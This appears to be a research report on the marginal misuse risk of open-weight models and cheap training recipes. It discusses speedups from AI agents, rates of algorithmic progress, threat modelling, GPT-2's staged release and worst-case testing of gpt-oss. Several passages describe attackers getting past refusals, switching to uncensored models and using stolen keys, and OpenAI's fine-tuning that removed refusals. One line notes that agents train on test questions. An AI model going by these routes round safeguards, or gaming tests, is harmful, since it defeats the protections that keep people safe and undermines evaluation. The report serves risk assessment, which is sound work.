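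Anthropic reports far larger speedups. It says its models have made a piece of training code between about 3 and 52 times faster, with the newer models at the top of that range. Prime Intellect describes Anthropic's internal research test as optimising a model on a CPU node, meaning general-purpose processors instead of the GPUs that developers normally train on. Most of the difference between a factor of 52 and the 1.5% that Opus 4.8 gained in METR's experiment probably comes from the starting point. Standard fixes can speed up slow code a lot, but record 78 was already the product of almost two years of competition. Even in the speedrun, where training became 31 times faster overall, METR attributes a factor of about 21 to changes that took little or moderate expertise.

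A large speed-up can come entirely from known techniques. Such a speed-up has little value for someone who downloads nanochat, because that code is already fast.

Building a model involves much more than optimising code. An agent that optimises code starts with a working program and a single number to improve, and it can test each change within minutes. Someone building a model has to decide what the model should do, find suitable data, pay for the hardware and notice when a good score is misleading. If a project takes 40 hours, including four spent waiting for the model to train, making the training code 52 times faster saves just under four hours, or about 10% of the total.

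Other self-reported figures have the same weakness. METR cites an estimate of about fourfold higher productivity from Anthropic's report on its Mythos Preview model and an estimate of about twofold from its own work, and notes that both sources advise caution. Anthropic has also reported an eightfold increase in the lines of code its staff add, but research doesn't necessarily increase in proportion to code. These figures also describe professionals at an AI company or experienced developers. A beginner might gain more because they have more room to improve, or less because they can't spot the agent's mistakes.

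### The trial that would measure help for novices

None of these experiments included a novice. Rank and colleagues tested agents working alone, and METR compared agents with specialists. The difference between their results doesn't measure the effect of an agent on a novice's work. An assessor also can't assume that this effect is positive. METR cites a 2025 study in which people working with AI did worse than people working without it. METR would like a direct comparison of people with and without AI help, but says such an experiment is hard to organise.

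For hobby-scale training it should be manageable. The researchers would recruit adults who can install software but have never trained a language model, and assign them at random to four groups:

- the internet only
- the internet and an AI agent
- the internet and a finished recipe like the team's
- the internet, an AI agent and the recipe

Each participant would get a week and $300 of rented computing. They would first train a GPT-2-grade model and turn it into a chatbot, then adapt a downloaded four-billion-parameter model to a harmless specialist subject. The researchers would record how many people finish, how long they take, what they spend, and where the others give up. They would also score each model on questions that neither the participants nor the agents had seen, because agents often train on the test questions.

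If 30% of people finish without an agent and 60% finish with one, a trial with about 40 people in each group would have roughly a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. Four groups of that size would require 160 participants and at most $48,000 of computing, plus payments to participants and agent fees. Detecting a smaller difference would require more people.

For the university team, the most useful comparison is between the two groups that have an agent. If people with an agent finish about as often without the recipe as with it, publishing the recipe will enable few additional people to train a model. If the recipe makes a large difference, the colleague's second claim is right, at least for models of this size. The answer would need updating as agents improve, since a trial with Sonnet 4.5 in late 2025 would have shown little about what a beginner could do with Fable 5 a year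 later.

### Which obstacle remains for each class of model

Skill is the main remaining obstacle to training hobby-scale models, and not much is needed. The text is free and the computing costs a few hundred dollars at most. Designing a better recipe still takes expertise, but someone with a finished one mainly needs to rent a server, start the script and deal with errors. AI agents have handled harder problems than these in post-training, so AI tools probably increase the number of people who can train such a model, though nobody can say by how much without a trial.

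How much AI tools reduce the work of training a mid-size model depends on whether someone adapts an existing model or trains one from scratch. Adapting an eight-billion-parameter model can cost a few dollars in computing, and AI agents can already run a basic fine-tuning job. People more often lack the data, or the judgement to tell whether the training worked. Agents do best where good examples are easy to find online and a test gives a clear score. A specialist field may have neither, and a novice who can't do the work will also struggle to judge the model's answers.

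Training an eight-billion-parameter model from scratch takes trillions of tokens of text and about $1.5 million of computing, which the user would have to pay for however skilled the agent was. Agents may well help with the engineering, but the experiments above provide little evidence of how much. The largest models in them had four billion parameters, and the agents only adapted those models rather than training them from scratch. The pretraining experiments used models of 124 million parameters, and METR warns that tricks that work at that size may not work on much larger models.

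Most users of near-frontier open-weight models do no training, so help with training doesn't affect whether they can get one. Their main obstacle is the hardware to run the model and, if they want to fine-tune it, the skill to spread the work over many chips. Building such a model from scratch still depends first on compute, then on data and a team of specialists, so an agent that saves a few weeks of an engineer's time does little for someone who cannot pay for the chips.

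## Projecting how fast a given capability becomes cheap to reproduce

AI tools don't remove the computing cost of training mid-size and larger models, but that cost falls every year. An assessor therefore needs to estimate when people with smaller budgets will be able to afford a capability that only a rich company can afford now, and whether they will have got it some other way by then.

### From dollars to performance

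Pilz and colleagues put the link between money and performance into one formula:

> p = f<sub>a</sub>(f<sub>h</sub>(i))

Here i is the number of dollars spent on training compute. Hardware price-performance, f<sub>h</sub>, converts those dollars into operations, and algorithmic efficiency, f<sub>a</sub>, converts the operations into performance p, such as how well a language model predicts text. Spending more gives a better model, and both f<sub>h</sub> and f<sub>a</sub> improve over time as chips get cheaper and researchers find better methods.

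If someone spends $1 million every year, p rises because next year's chips supply more operations for that sum and next year's methods get more out of each operation. This is the performance effect. The access effect follows because if $1 million buys a higher p next year, a smaller sum will be enough to reach the level it buys today. On a graph of performance against spending, the same improvement produces both effects by moving the whole curve up, which also moves it to the left.

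Large investors can keep their lead because falling costs help them too. Suppose better hardware and methods together make training ten times cheaper for everyone. The university team's $250 then buys what used to cost $2,500, and a company's $500 million buys what would have cost $5 billion. The team can do things it couldn't before, but the company still has two million times the budget.

A lead of this kind is only partly reassuring, because a model that passes some fixed level of ability is dangerous however far ahead the best models are. The leaders can use their advantage for defence, for example by finding software weaknesses before weaker models can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues doubt that this works everywhere. Even a very good protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a slightly worse one.

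The lead of the top developers shrinks as performance approaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so spending more on them improves them very little and latecomers catch up. The ceiling can also be practical. For example, a weak language model may already catch most of the phrases that a content filter needs to block. Some harmful tasks probably have practical ceilings too, and for those tasks a model behind the frontier would be nearly as useful as the best one.

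Rising investment increases the lead that top developers have over others. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. Secrecy also increases the lead. OpenAI published the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 but almost nothing comparable for GPT-4, and unpublished advances reach other developers only through leaks, staff who change jobs, or independent rediscovery.

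Performance in the formula is measured directly and improves smoothly, whereas an ability such as writing working exploits can appear suddenly. Every projection of an ability's cost assumes that the ability appears at a known level of performance, but often nobody knows that level until a model has reached it.

### How quickly methods improve

Researchers usually express algorithmic progress as the factor by which the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability falls each year. At 3x a year, a model that took 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train could be matched two years later with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Better training data counts as progress here, even though it isn't strictly an algorithm.

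The older figure of about 3x comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), that paper's statistical analysis of 231 models from 2012 to 2023 found that the pretraining compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of ability, C. They then assumed that

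> C = k × log(F) + b

where F is training compute, k is how much ability extra compute adds, and b is the quality of the methods. (If two developers use equally good methods, b cancels out and only the ratio of their compute separates them, which is the persistent lead again.) When b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same ability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). With k at 0.168 and Δb at 0.297, the result is about 6x.

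The estimate of k is weak because Ho and colleagues could base it on only three families of Meta's models, with four models in each. LLaMA 2 alone gives 4x a year, and LLaMA 3.1 alone gives 20x. With statistical error included, the range is 1x (no progress) to 50x.

The highest figures come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how fast the compute needed to match an ability falls once one developer has reached it. For each of a series of scores on a combined index of tests, the method draws a line through the models that reached that score with less compute than any earlier model had. The median line falls by 16x a year, and an average using weights the author chose falls by about 60x.

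Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews all of these estimates. Its author, who worked on some of them, calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and gives his own best guess.

| Source | What it covers | Fall in compute per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3x | 1.5x to 64x, with updated data |
| Ho and colleagues | Mostly pretraining, distilled models left out | 6x | 1x to 50x |
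| Epoch AI | All training, a personal guess | 10x | 2x to 50x |
| MIRI | Catch-up, 2023–2025, distilled models included | 16x to 60x | 2x to 200x, around a best guess of 20x |

### Why the estimates differ

The estimates differ partly because they count different things. The 3x figure leaves out post-training, which has improved greatly since 2023. The estimates also treat distilled models differently. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models because they wanted to measure what a model's own training compute achieves. MIRI's author included them, reasoning that followers will use whatever models already exist.

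Keeping them is better for a question about diffusion. But, as with Alpaca, the low figure omits the cost of the teacher model, so the fast rates apply only to people who can access one.

The rest of the disagreement comes from thin and noisy data. In MIRI's analysis, the yearly fall in compute needed ranges from 2x at one score to 30,000x at another. The 30,000x line starts with Grok 3, which took an enormous amount of compute. About a week later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score with far less, and nobody believes the field progressed that much in a week. Choosing the model with the lowest compute estimate at each point also tends to select models whose compute was underestimated.

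A critic in the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argued that Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model were driving the result. When the author reran the analysis without them, the weighted average dropped to 44x but the median stayed at 16x, which is a good reason to trust the median more. For the year to September 2026, the author forecast a fall of 20x and the critic about 13x.

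Other problems probably make the catch-up figures too high. Developers increasingly tune their models to well-known tests. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, also move some of the cost from training to use, where these estimates don't count it. The cost of use is falling more slowly than the catch-up figures suggest. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of a given test performance fell by 5x to 10x a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* attributes about 3.2x of the yearly fall for open-weight models to better algorithms, after removing the effect of hardware. These prices are for running models, so they are only a loose check on training.

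### A worked projection

The following example is illustrative. Suppose a company first reaches some ability with a training run that costs $100 million, about what GPT-4 reportedly cost. Hardware price-performance doubles every two years, which is a factor of 1.41 a year. If algorithmic progress is 6x a year, the cost falls by 1.41 × 6, or about 8.5x a year. It is $11.8 million after one year and $1.4 million after two, and it passes $1 million after 2.2 years. In general:

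> years = log(starting cost ÷ target cost) ÷ log(1.41 × yearly algorithmic progress)

| Algorithmic progress per year | Years until the run costs $1 million | Years until the run costs $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 3.2 | 8.0 |
| 6x | 2.2 | 5.4 |
| 16x | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| 60x | 1.0 | 2.6 |

The hardware assumption matters much less than the algorithm assumption. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* gives a doubling time of 2.07 years for chips used in machine learning, and its *Chip performance per dollar* gives 1.7 years for 2023 to 2025. Using the faster rate shortens the 3.2 years in the first row to 3.1. When demand pushes rents up, as it did in 2026, renters may see no improvement for a while. With no improvement, the first row would be 4.2 years and the last row 1.1.

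These prices cover only the final run. If experiments raise the total tenfold, a $1 million budget becomes enough 1.6 years later at 3x, or half a year later at 60x.

Past cases mostly fall at the slow end. Two years after GPT-3, the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. That is a fall of 3.2x a year including hardware improvements, or about 2.2x without them. MIRI's author compared two more recent models from the Qwen family. The newer one, released 7.5 months after its predecessor, did better with about a tenth of the compute, a rate of roughly 40x a year. He picked the pair himself, and both were close to the most efficient models of their time, so the comparison shows that such rates occur but not that they are typical.

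### Downloading usually comes first

Advanced open-weight models trail the best closed models by months. Even if training efficiency improves 60x a year, it takes a year before the same capability can be trained for $1 million, and two and a half years before a hobbyist can train it for $1,000. At 3x a year, the hobbyist waits eight years. So recent capabilities become available as free downloads before they become cheap to train.

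The fast rows of the table are also less alarming than they look. They depend partly on distillation, and the easiest teacher model to use without restriction is a strong open-weight one. Where such a model exists, a misuser can run it directly instead of training another.

This ordering depends on developers continuing to release weights. If they stopped, the models already in circulation would remain, but the table would become the relevant forecast for any newer ability. The same would happen on a smaller scale if open developers kept one dangerous ability out of their models, or if the lag grew beyond a year and the 60x rate turned out to be right. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a possible outcome in which people train catastrophically dangerous models on small clusters that nobody monitors, or eventually on a single consumer GPU.

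But progress would probably slow in such a world. Followers would have fewer published models to learn from, and companies can restrict who uses their closed models. Anthropic, for example, reportedly cut off OpenAI employees' access to Claude.

The ordering also fails for an ability that needs only a narrow model. Biological tools like AlphaFold never cost $100 million to train, so nobody has to wait for a run of that size to get cheaper, and there may be no equivalent to download.

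### Progress on small budgets

All the rates in the table come from data strongly influenced by large models, and they may not hold for small ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training models with up to 29 million parameters. They compared the Transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer's advantage grew with compute. To match its performance, the LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP and 26 times as much at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>.

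At the smallest scales, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain in algorithmic efficiency of less than 100x between 2012 and 2023, while the statistical analysis behind the 3x estimate implies 22,000x over the same period. They attribute most of the gap to the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and amount of training text, both of which help mainly in large runs. For a run of 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, better algorithms may have brought a gain of only about 20x in a decade, less than the 32x that Moore's law would give for hardware.

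*Algorithmic progress in language models* tested for this kind of effect and found it negligible. The newer experiments are more direct evidence, but they are tiny, and applying their results to frontier models means extrapolating over about five orders of magnitude. They also omit post-training and take the effect of better data from other studies.

A nanochat run, at 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, lies between the small experiments and the frontier. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) summarise the findings of Gundlach's group as 1.5x a year at small scale and 2.5x at the frontier. They also credit algorithms with a 700-fold fall between 2019 and 2026 in the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level, or about 2.5x a year. The GPT-2 price series gives about 2x a year after removing the hardware gain. For hobby-scale training from scratch,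 2x is therefore a better assumption than 16x, and under it the $100 million ability takes 4.4 years to reach $1 million. Slower progress on small budgets makes downloading a model more attractive relative to training one.

Small models could improve faster than this through distillation and better data, so the university team should consider both ends of the range. The eight-billion-parameter model priced earlier costs 6,000 times as much to train as the team's chatbot. At 2x a year, a $250 run would match that larger model in a little over eight years. At 60x, it would take two years. If the team clears its recipe because the chatbot is weak, it should therefore test again well before two years have passed, using the best recipe available at the time.

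## Comparing with what a misuser can already get

Whether a $250 training run would make someone more dangerous depends on what that person could use instead, which a projection of when the run will match some ability doesn't show. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for making this comparison, based on threat modelling, the practice in computer security of working out who might attack a system and how. The method estimates the marginal risk of open-weight models from deliberate misuse, not from accidents or systems that escape human control.

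### The six steps

1. **Name the threat.** The assessor states the harm, who would cause it, how, and with what resources. "Cybersecurity" is too broad, because finding weaknesses in software and writing malware need separate analyses.
2. **Describe the existing risk.** This is the harm that people do, or could do, without the model.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** These include technical measures such as spam filters, and also laws and police work.
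4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** The assessor asks what the model lets people do that they couldn't do before, and whether the existing defences would stop it. A model that repeats biological facts from Wikipedia adds nothing here.
5. **Judge how easily people could defend against the added risk.** Defenders can build new tools, sometimes with the same model.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** A forecast that models will soon be cheaper to run, for example, can change the result.

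Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for attackers finding software weaknesses automatically, but considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Attackers had long had free tools for finding weaknesses, including fuzzers, which feed a program unusual input until it fails. Defenders run the same tools and can repair what they find. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no attacker who had succeeded with an open model. Photoshop had made fake sexual images possible for years, but anyone can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and once somebody shares the fine-tuned model, people without any skill can use it. The models ran on ordinary phones and laptops, victims had already come forward, and good defences were hard to find.

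An assessor would now have to redo the cybersecurity case. *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that in May 2026 Google described criminals preparing a mass attack through a previously unknown software flaw, and had high confidence that AI had helped them develop it. The method helps here because it shows which step has changed.

Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. An incomplete study may still be right, but it isn't enough by itself to show that open models add risk. The method also can't settle whether to release a model, because it leaves out the benefits and any dangers that nobody has thought of.

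### Which comparison to use

The answer at the fourth step depends heavily on the alternative that the assessor has in mind.

Almost any capable model looks risky if the assessment doesn't measure what people can already find with a search engine. Researchers at MIT found that language models could give accurate information about pathogens that might cause a pandemic. Stanford HAI, the university institute where some of Kapoor's co-authors work, calls the study a cautionary tale because it made no comparison with web search. Two later studies made that comparison and found no significant increase in access to such information, though they tested models from 2023 and early 2024. Even a careful comparison with the internet overstates what a new release adds, because it counts help that people already get from other models.

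A comparison with closed models has to cover their safeguards as well as their ability. A company can refuse requests, watch for misuse and ban accounts, so a downloadable model of equal ability may still add risk. How much depends on how well those controls work. On AI Snake Oil, a newsletter by two of the paper's authors, a reader argued that closed models are better protected against people who write fraudulent emails. One of the authors replied that the text can be innocent because the harm is in the link or attachment, which the model doesn't process, and that a model that refused to write persuasive emails would be useless to marketers. The reader answered that the company can see the whole account, including every other request. That answer is probably stronger for a cyberattack, which takes many requests, than for a single email. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk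 Management* (2026) still lists the added risk of open models over closed ones as unclear.

The most lenient comparison for a new open-weight model is with the best existing one, which already has the features that make open models hard to control. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a biology test, and that other leading open models did about as well. So on that test, gpt-oss-120b added almost nothing to what people could already download, even if it would have added a lot to what they could find with a search engine. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) reports that OpenAI approved the release partly because the model was less capable than the best closed models. That reason is weak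 on its own, because OpenAI can monitor its closed models, and a slight gap in capability doesn't make up for an open model being impossible to monitor.

The right comparison for a single release is the best alternative that the person named in the first step could get and use. In 2026, that is usually an open-weight model or a closed model whose safeguards the person can get around.

| Compared with | The team's one-billion-parameter chatbot | An adapted eight-billion-parameter model |
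|---|---|---|
| The internet alone | Adds little, because its facts are unreliable | May add a lot |
| Closed models | Far less capable, and unmonitored | Less capable, but unmonitored and easy to strip of refusals |
| The best open-weight model | Adds nothing | Adds little, with two exceptions |

### The recipe and the adapted model

A criminal with little technical skill might want a model's help to break into company networks. Such criminals already have hacking tools and AI models, and companies defend themselves with software updates and several layers of security. The team's chatbot would be a poor assistant for this work. It lacks refusals, but so do many models already available. Hugging Face lists over 6,000 models whose refusals people have removed by one common method, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*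 (2026).

The colleague could object that the team is publishing a recipe, not a model. The fair comparison is then with nanochat and the coding agents that can already run it. The team's automation may well let more people train a chatbot, and the proposed trial with novices would show whether it does. But their chatbots would be worse than ones they could download for free. This assumes that models trained with the recipe stay well behind the best downloadable ones, and that the criminal can run one of those.

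The largest open-weight models need expensive servers, while an adapted eight-billion-parameter model runs on a single good graphics card. This difference limits misuse less than it seems to, because criminals can pay for access to a model on someone else's hardware. One reseller advertised access at around ten cents per million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026). A small adapted model therefore adds capability mainly for misusers who insist on working offline with cheap equipment.

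The other exception is a model trained on dangerous knowledge that isn't public. No existing download is a fair substitute for such a model, so the assessor should treat publishing it much like publishing the data. A model adapted with public text doesn't qualify, because anyone else can repeat the work for a few dollars and a stronger model has probably learned much of the same material.

### The release of GPT-2

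OpenAI faced an early version of this problem in 2019. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company announced GPT-2 in February but released only the smallest of four versions, because it feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. It released a model with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. Between releases, outside partners studied how people might misuse the models' text and how convincing it was, while OpenAI monitored forums known for disinformation and hate campaigns.

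Holding the model back could work only while few people were able and willing to copy it. By August more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had done so, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. None had yet published the full-size model. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, had intended to publish his copy but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Two graduate students at Brown University and their co-authors did release a 1.5-billion-parameter copy, so that others could build on it. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, explains that OpenAI's strategy relied on such models being difficult to reproduce. The students and their co-authors had to reconstruct the training text, which OpenAI had kept private. In 2023 people were still downloading the reconstructed dataset nearly 500,000 times a month, according to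 Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

OpenAI saw no strong evidence of misuse before the final release of GPT-2. Some forum users had talked about misusing the model, but they showed little technical understanding, and the talk had declined by May. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that skilled criminals and governments are much harder to observe. OpenAI's partners at the Middlebury Institute also showed that people could fine-tune GPT-2 to produce extremist propaganda, one of the harms OpenAI had feared.

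This does not show whether the delay prevented harm or OpenAI had overestimated the danger. Oren Etzioni, whose institute released a similar model in stages, praised the intent but doubted that "all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field needed examples of how to handle high-stakes research and had to create them.

The delay gave people nine months to study the model and prepare. Delaying a GPT-2 grade model today probably wouldn't give them as long. In 2019 few groups could train one, and OpenAI could talk to them individually. Training is now cheap and the instructions are public. Weights can also leak before the planned release date. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that in 2022 Stability AI first offered its image model Stable Diffusion only through a hosted service, and the weights leaked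 12 days later.

Anyone has been able to download GPT-2 since November 2019, so in the university team's case, a cheap way to train an equally capable model gives a misuser almost no new ability.

### What criminals use

The published evidence on criminals fits this account. According to RUSI, most documented criminal use of AI has involved closed models. In *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, Biasini (2026) studied logs that attackers left on their own machines while using commercial AI tools. The attackers usually got past refusals without sophisticated tricks, and one switched to an uncensored model after a refusal. Biasini found that the results depended largely on the attackers' existing skill. Novices produced malicious programs with limited functions and struggled to improve them, while skilled users built far more complex ones.

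Others steal their access. ETN's *Rikolliset myyvät pääsyä kaupallisiin kielimalleihin* reports that the security firm Check Point tracked an operation that collected almost 3,000 working keys and login details for AI services in about seven weeks. Some criminals now sell tools that run on stolen keys, so the key's owner pays for the computing.

Interest in open-weight models is growing too. Help Net Security reports that another security firm, Bitsight, followed thousands of posts on 16 criminal forums from February to August 2026. Mentions of open-weight models rose sharply, especially among skilled users, who value having no company check their requests. Mentions of chatbots sold under criminal brand names fell by 8.7%. So criminals who leave closed services seem to prefer a strong model trained by a legitimate developer.

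Organisations that did train on another company's model outputs had very different aims. In September 2026 Anthropic accused seven China-based AI labs of distilling its Claude models without permission. It attributed 151 million exchanges to operators linked to Alibaba, according to LBC's *Anthropic disrupted 'malicious use' of AI for cyberattacks, conventional weapons development*. These are a competitor's allegations, but the accused companies have large computing budgets and want better products.

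All this evidence is biased towards closed models. Anthropic can find misuse of Claude because it oversees the systems Claude runs on, but a downloaded model can run on hardware that no developer sees, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* points out. Biasini's logs come only from cloud services, and Bitsight counted posts, not attacks. Open models therefore probably account for a larger share of misuse than has been documented. The evidence is somewhat better on training from scratch. People who openly discuss stolen keys and modified models would have little reason to keep quiet about training their own if that worked better. A government could still train one in secret, but it doesn't need the team's recipe to do so.

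### When nobody has seen any harm

Readers of AI Snake Oil objected that the paper seemed to call the risks low. One mentioned a company that had lost $25 million to a faked video of its finance chief. The authors replied that "marginal" risk means risk compared with that of closed models and other technology such as the internet, not small risk. They said a model could have a high marginal risk, and they want people to assess it before harm occurs.

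There is still a danger of treating a lack of evidence as good news. How reassuring it is depends on the chance that somebody would have noticed the harm. If p is the assessor's initial estimate that people are misusing a model, and d is the chance that monitoring would detect it, then after monitoring finds nothing:

> chance of misuse = p × (1 − d) ÷ (1 − p × d)

Suppose p is 30%. If monitoring has a 50% chance of catching misuse, finding none lowers the estimate to 18%. If the chance is 10%, the estimate falls only to 28%. For OpenAI's forum monitoring, the chance was perhaps closer to 50% for amateurs and closer to 10% for governments.

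Rare disasters are even harder to rule out. If an attack has a 2% chance of happening each year, there is about a 90% chance that five years will pass without one. According to *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, risk teams at government AI institutes in Britain and the United States now treat a major terrorist attack with AI help as a credible concern, although none had yet taken place.

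Clark has since warned against the opposite error. In a passage that Willison (2024) quotes in *3rd June 2024*, Clark criticises using imagined future risks to justify present policy, because governments rarely give back the powers they receive.

The case for publishing the team's recipe depends on a better substitute being available, which anyone can check, and not on the absence of reported harm. Even if criminals were misusing GPT-2 grade models on a large scale, without this recipe they would still have GPT-2, nanochat and much stronger models they can download.

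### Small steps that add up

The hardest objection to answer is that a committee using this method can approve a series of releases that are dangerous in total. If it compares each release with the one before, each may add little risk while the total grows large. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in marginal risk can become substantial over time.

The GPT-2 release is a mild example of how the choice of baseline changes the measured gain. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of text from three of the models on a scale up to 10. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI said that the small gain of 0.19 points over the previous release made it more inclined to publish the full model. Compared with the 355-million-parameter model, released in May, the gain was 0.84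 points, more than four times as large.

Suppose that in January 2026 a determined novice has a 5% chance of completing some harmful task with the best available help. Every three months a new open-weight model raises that chance by one percentage point, and a committee refuses any release that adds more than two points. The committee therefore never refuses a release, and after three years the novice's chance is 17%.

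The steps are also too small for a modest trial to detect. A trial would need about 8,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of telling 5% from 6%, but only about 100 in each to tell 5% from 17%. A committee that tests only the latest step will therefore usually find "no significant increase", even when the total increase is large enough for a modest trial to detect.

One reply is to measure every release from a fixed reference date. If the committee allows at most five points above the level of January 2026, it refuses the sixth model, which would raise the chance to 11%. This works well as long as everyone obeys the committee. If a developer outside its reach publishes a model that raises the chance to 13%, the committee would still have to refuse a model at 12%, although anyone could already download something worse. The result also depends on the date chosen. The team's recipe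 would count as adding GPT-2's capabilities if measured from January 2019, but would add nothing if measured from January 2020.

Cumulative accounting avoids this problem by recording how much each release adds to the best available option and limiting the sum. The model at 12% adds nothing, so it passes. However, errors in the individual estimates can add up. If each of the 12 estimates is half a point too low, the total is six points too low, so someone still has to measure the total directly from time to time. Some authority also has to keep the record and enforce the limit on all developers, and those who release early use up the allowance.

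Simultaneous releases also complicate this kind of accounting. If two developers plan to publish equally capable models in the same week, each can argue that its own release adds no harm because the other model will be available anyway. These arguments can't justify both releases, so the committee would have to assess the two models together as one step.

Under an absolute limit, no developer may release a model that gives the novice more than, say, a 10% chance, whatever else is available. An article in Tech Policy Press argues similarly that developers should have to reduce risks to acceptable levels whether or not they release the weights. Anthropic's July 2026 proposal for mandatory safety testing of sufficiently powerful models (analysed by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, 2026) also starts from what a model can do. Developers can't evade such a limit by dividing a large increase in capability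 into small ones. But somebody has to choose the level with little evidence, and once a model above it is in circulation, refusing similar ones prevents little harm.

An absolute limit is the best protection of the three until someone crosses it. After that, the marginal comparison is more useful. In both cases, regular measurement from a fixed date would show how far the total has risen. Tse and colleagues add that a comparison at release doesn't settle how much harm could follow, because people can modify the model later. They propose defining in advance which changes should trigger a new evaluation.

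Small steps add up to greater danger only if they improve the best option a misuser has. Successive near-frontier open-weight models can do that, because each may be the strongest model available to download when it is released. The team's chatbot won't improve that option while it remains far behind those models. But its recipe is one of many small steps that make training cheaper, and cheaper training would matter much more to misusers if developers stopped publishing strong weights.

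## Testing what a modest model can do in dangerous fields

A committee that compares a model with its alternatives has to know what the model can do. Developers often report a refusal rate instead, which is the share of harmful requests the model turns down. That rate is useful for a chatbot that runs on a company's own servers, but much less useful for a downloadable model, because anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away.

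### Why the test must assume the worst

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected in the OpenAI study *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that developers of recent open models had tested only the version they released. An attacker can use a different version, so the assessor should assume that the model no longer refuses anything, no filter checks its answers, and somebody has trained it further in the dangerous field. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* likewise includes malicious fine-tuning in any worst-case assessment of an open model. According to Tse and colleagues, questioning the released model gives only a lower limit on what an attacker could get from it. They want auditors to have full access to the weights.

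Refusals can also distort a comparison between models. *FUSE* (2026) measures knowledge, defence and harm separately for 12 commercial models. Models that scored about the same on knowledge differed markedly in how well they were defended, and the answers of better-defended models were not necessarily less harmful when the defences failed. In the most extreme case, the provider's system silently blocked 78.6% of requests. Testing an open model through a hosted service like that partly measures the filter, which does not apply to someone who downloads the weights.

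A worst case also needs a limit on the attacker's budget, since an attacker with unlimited money could train a new model instead of using the one under review. Wallace and colleagues imagined a skilled team that could spend millions of dollars on computing and collect its own data, but could not build a model as good as OpenAI's from scratch. For the university team's recipe, a budget of a few thousand dollars is more realistic, because anyone with a million would start from a better model.

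### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues made a version of the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, that almost never refused requests. They then trained one copy further in biology, with access to a web browser, and another in computer security. They did not publish these copies.

They compared the results with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", a threshold in its safety policy. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat.

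The assumption about refusals matters a lot on one biology test, which requires long answers about the stages of making a biological threat. Human experts score about 20%. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused every question, but after the extra training the same model scored higher than the experts.

Its other results were less striking. The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On outside tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. It was usually the best of the open models, but most of its leads were small. The clearest lead came on a test based on 52 laboratory procedures that scientists had used themselves and written out, and that were not available online. The model had to work out what had gone wrong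 after a mistake in one step. Both the original gpt-oss and the further-trained version beat the other open models, though gpt-oss did worse than human experts.

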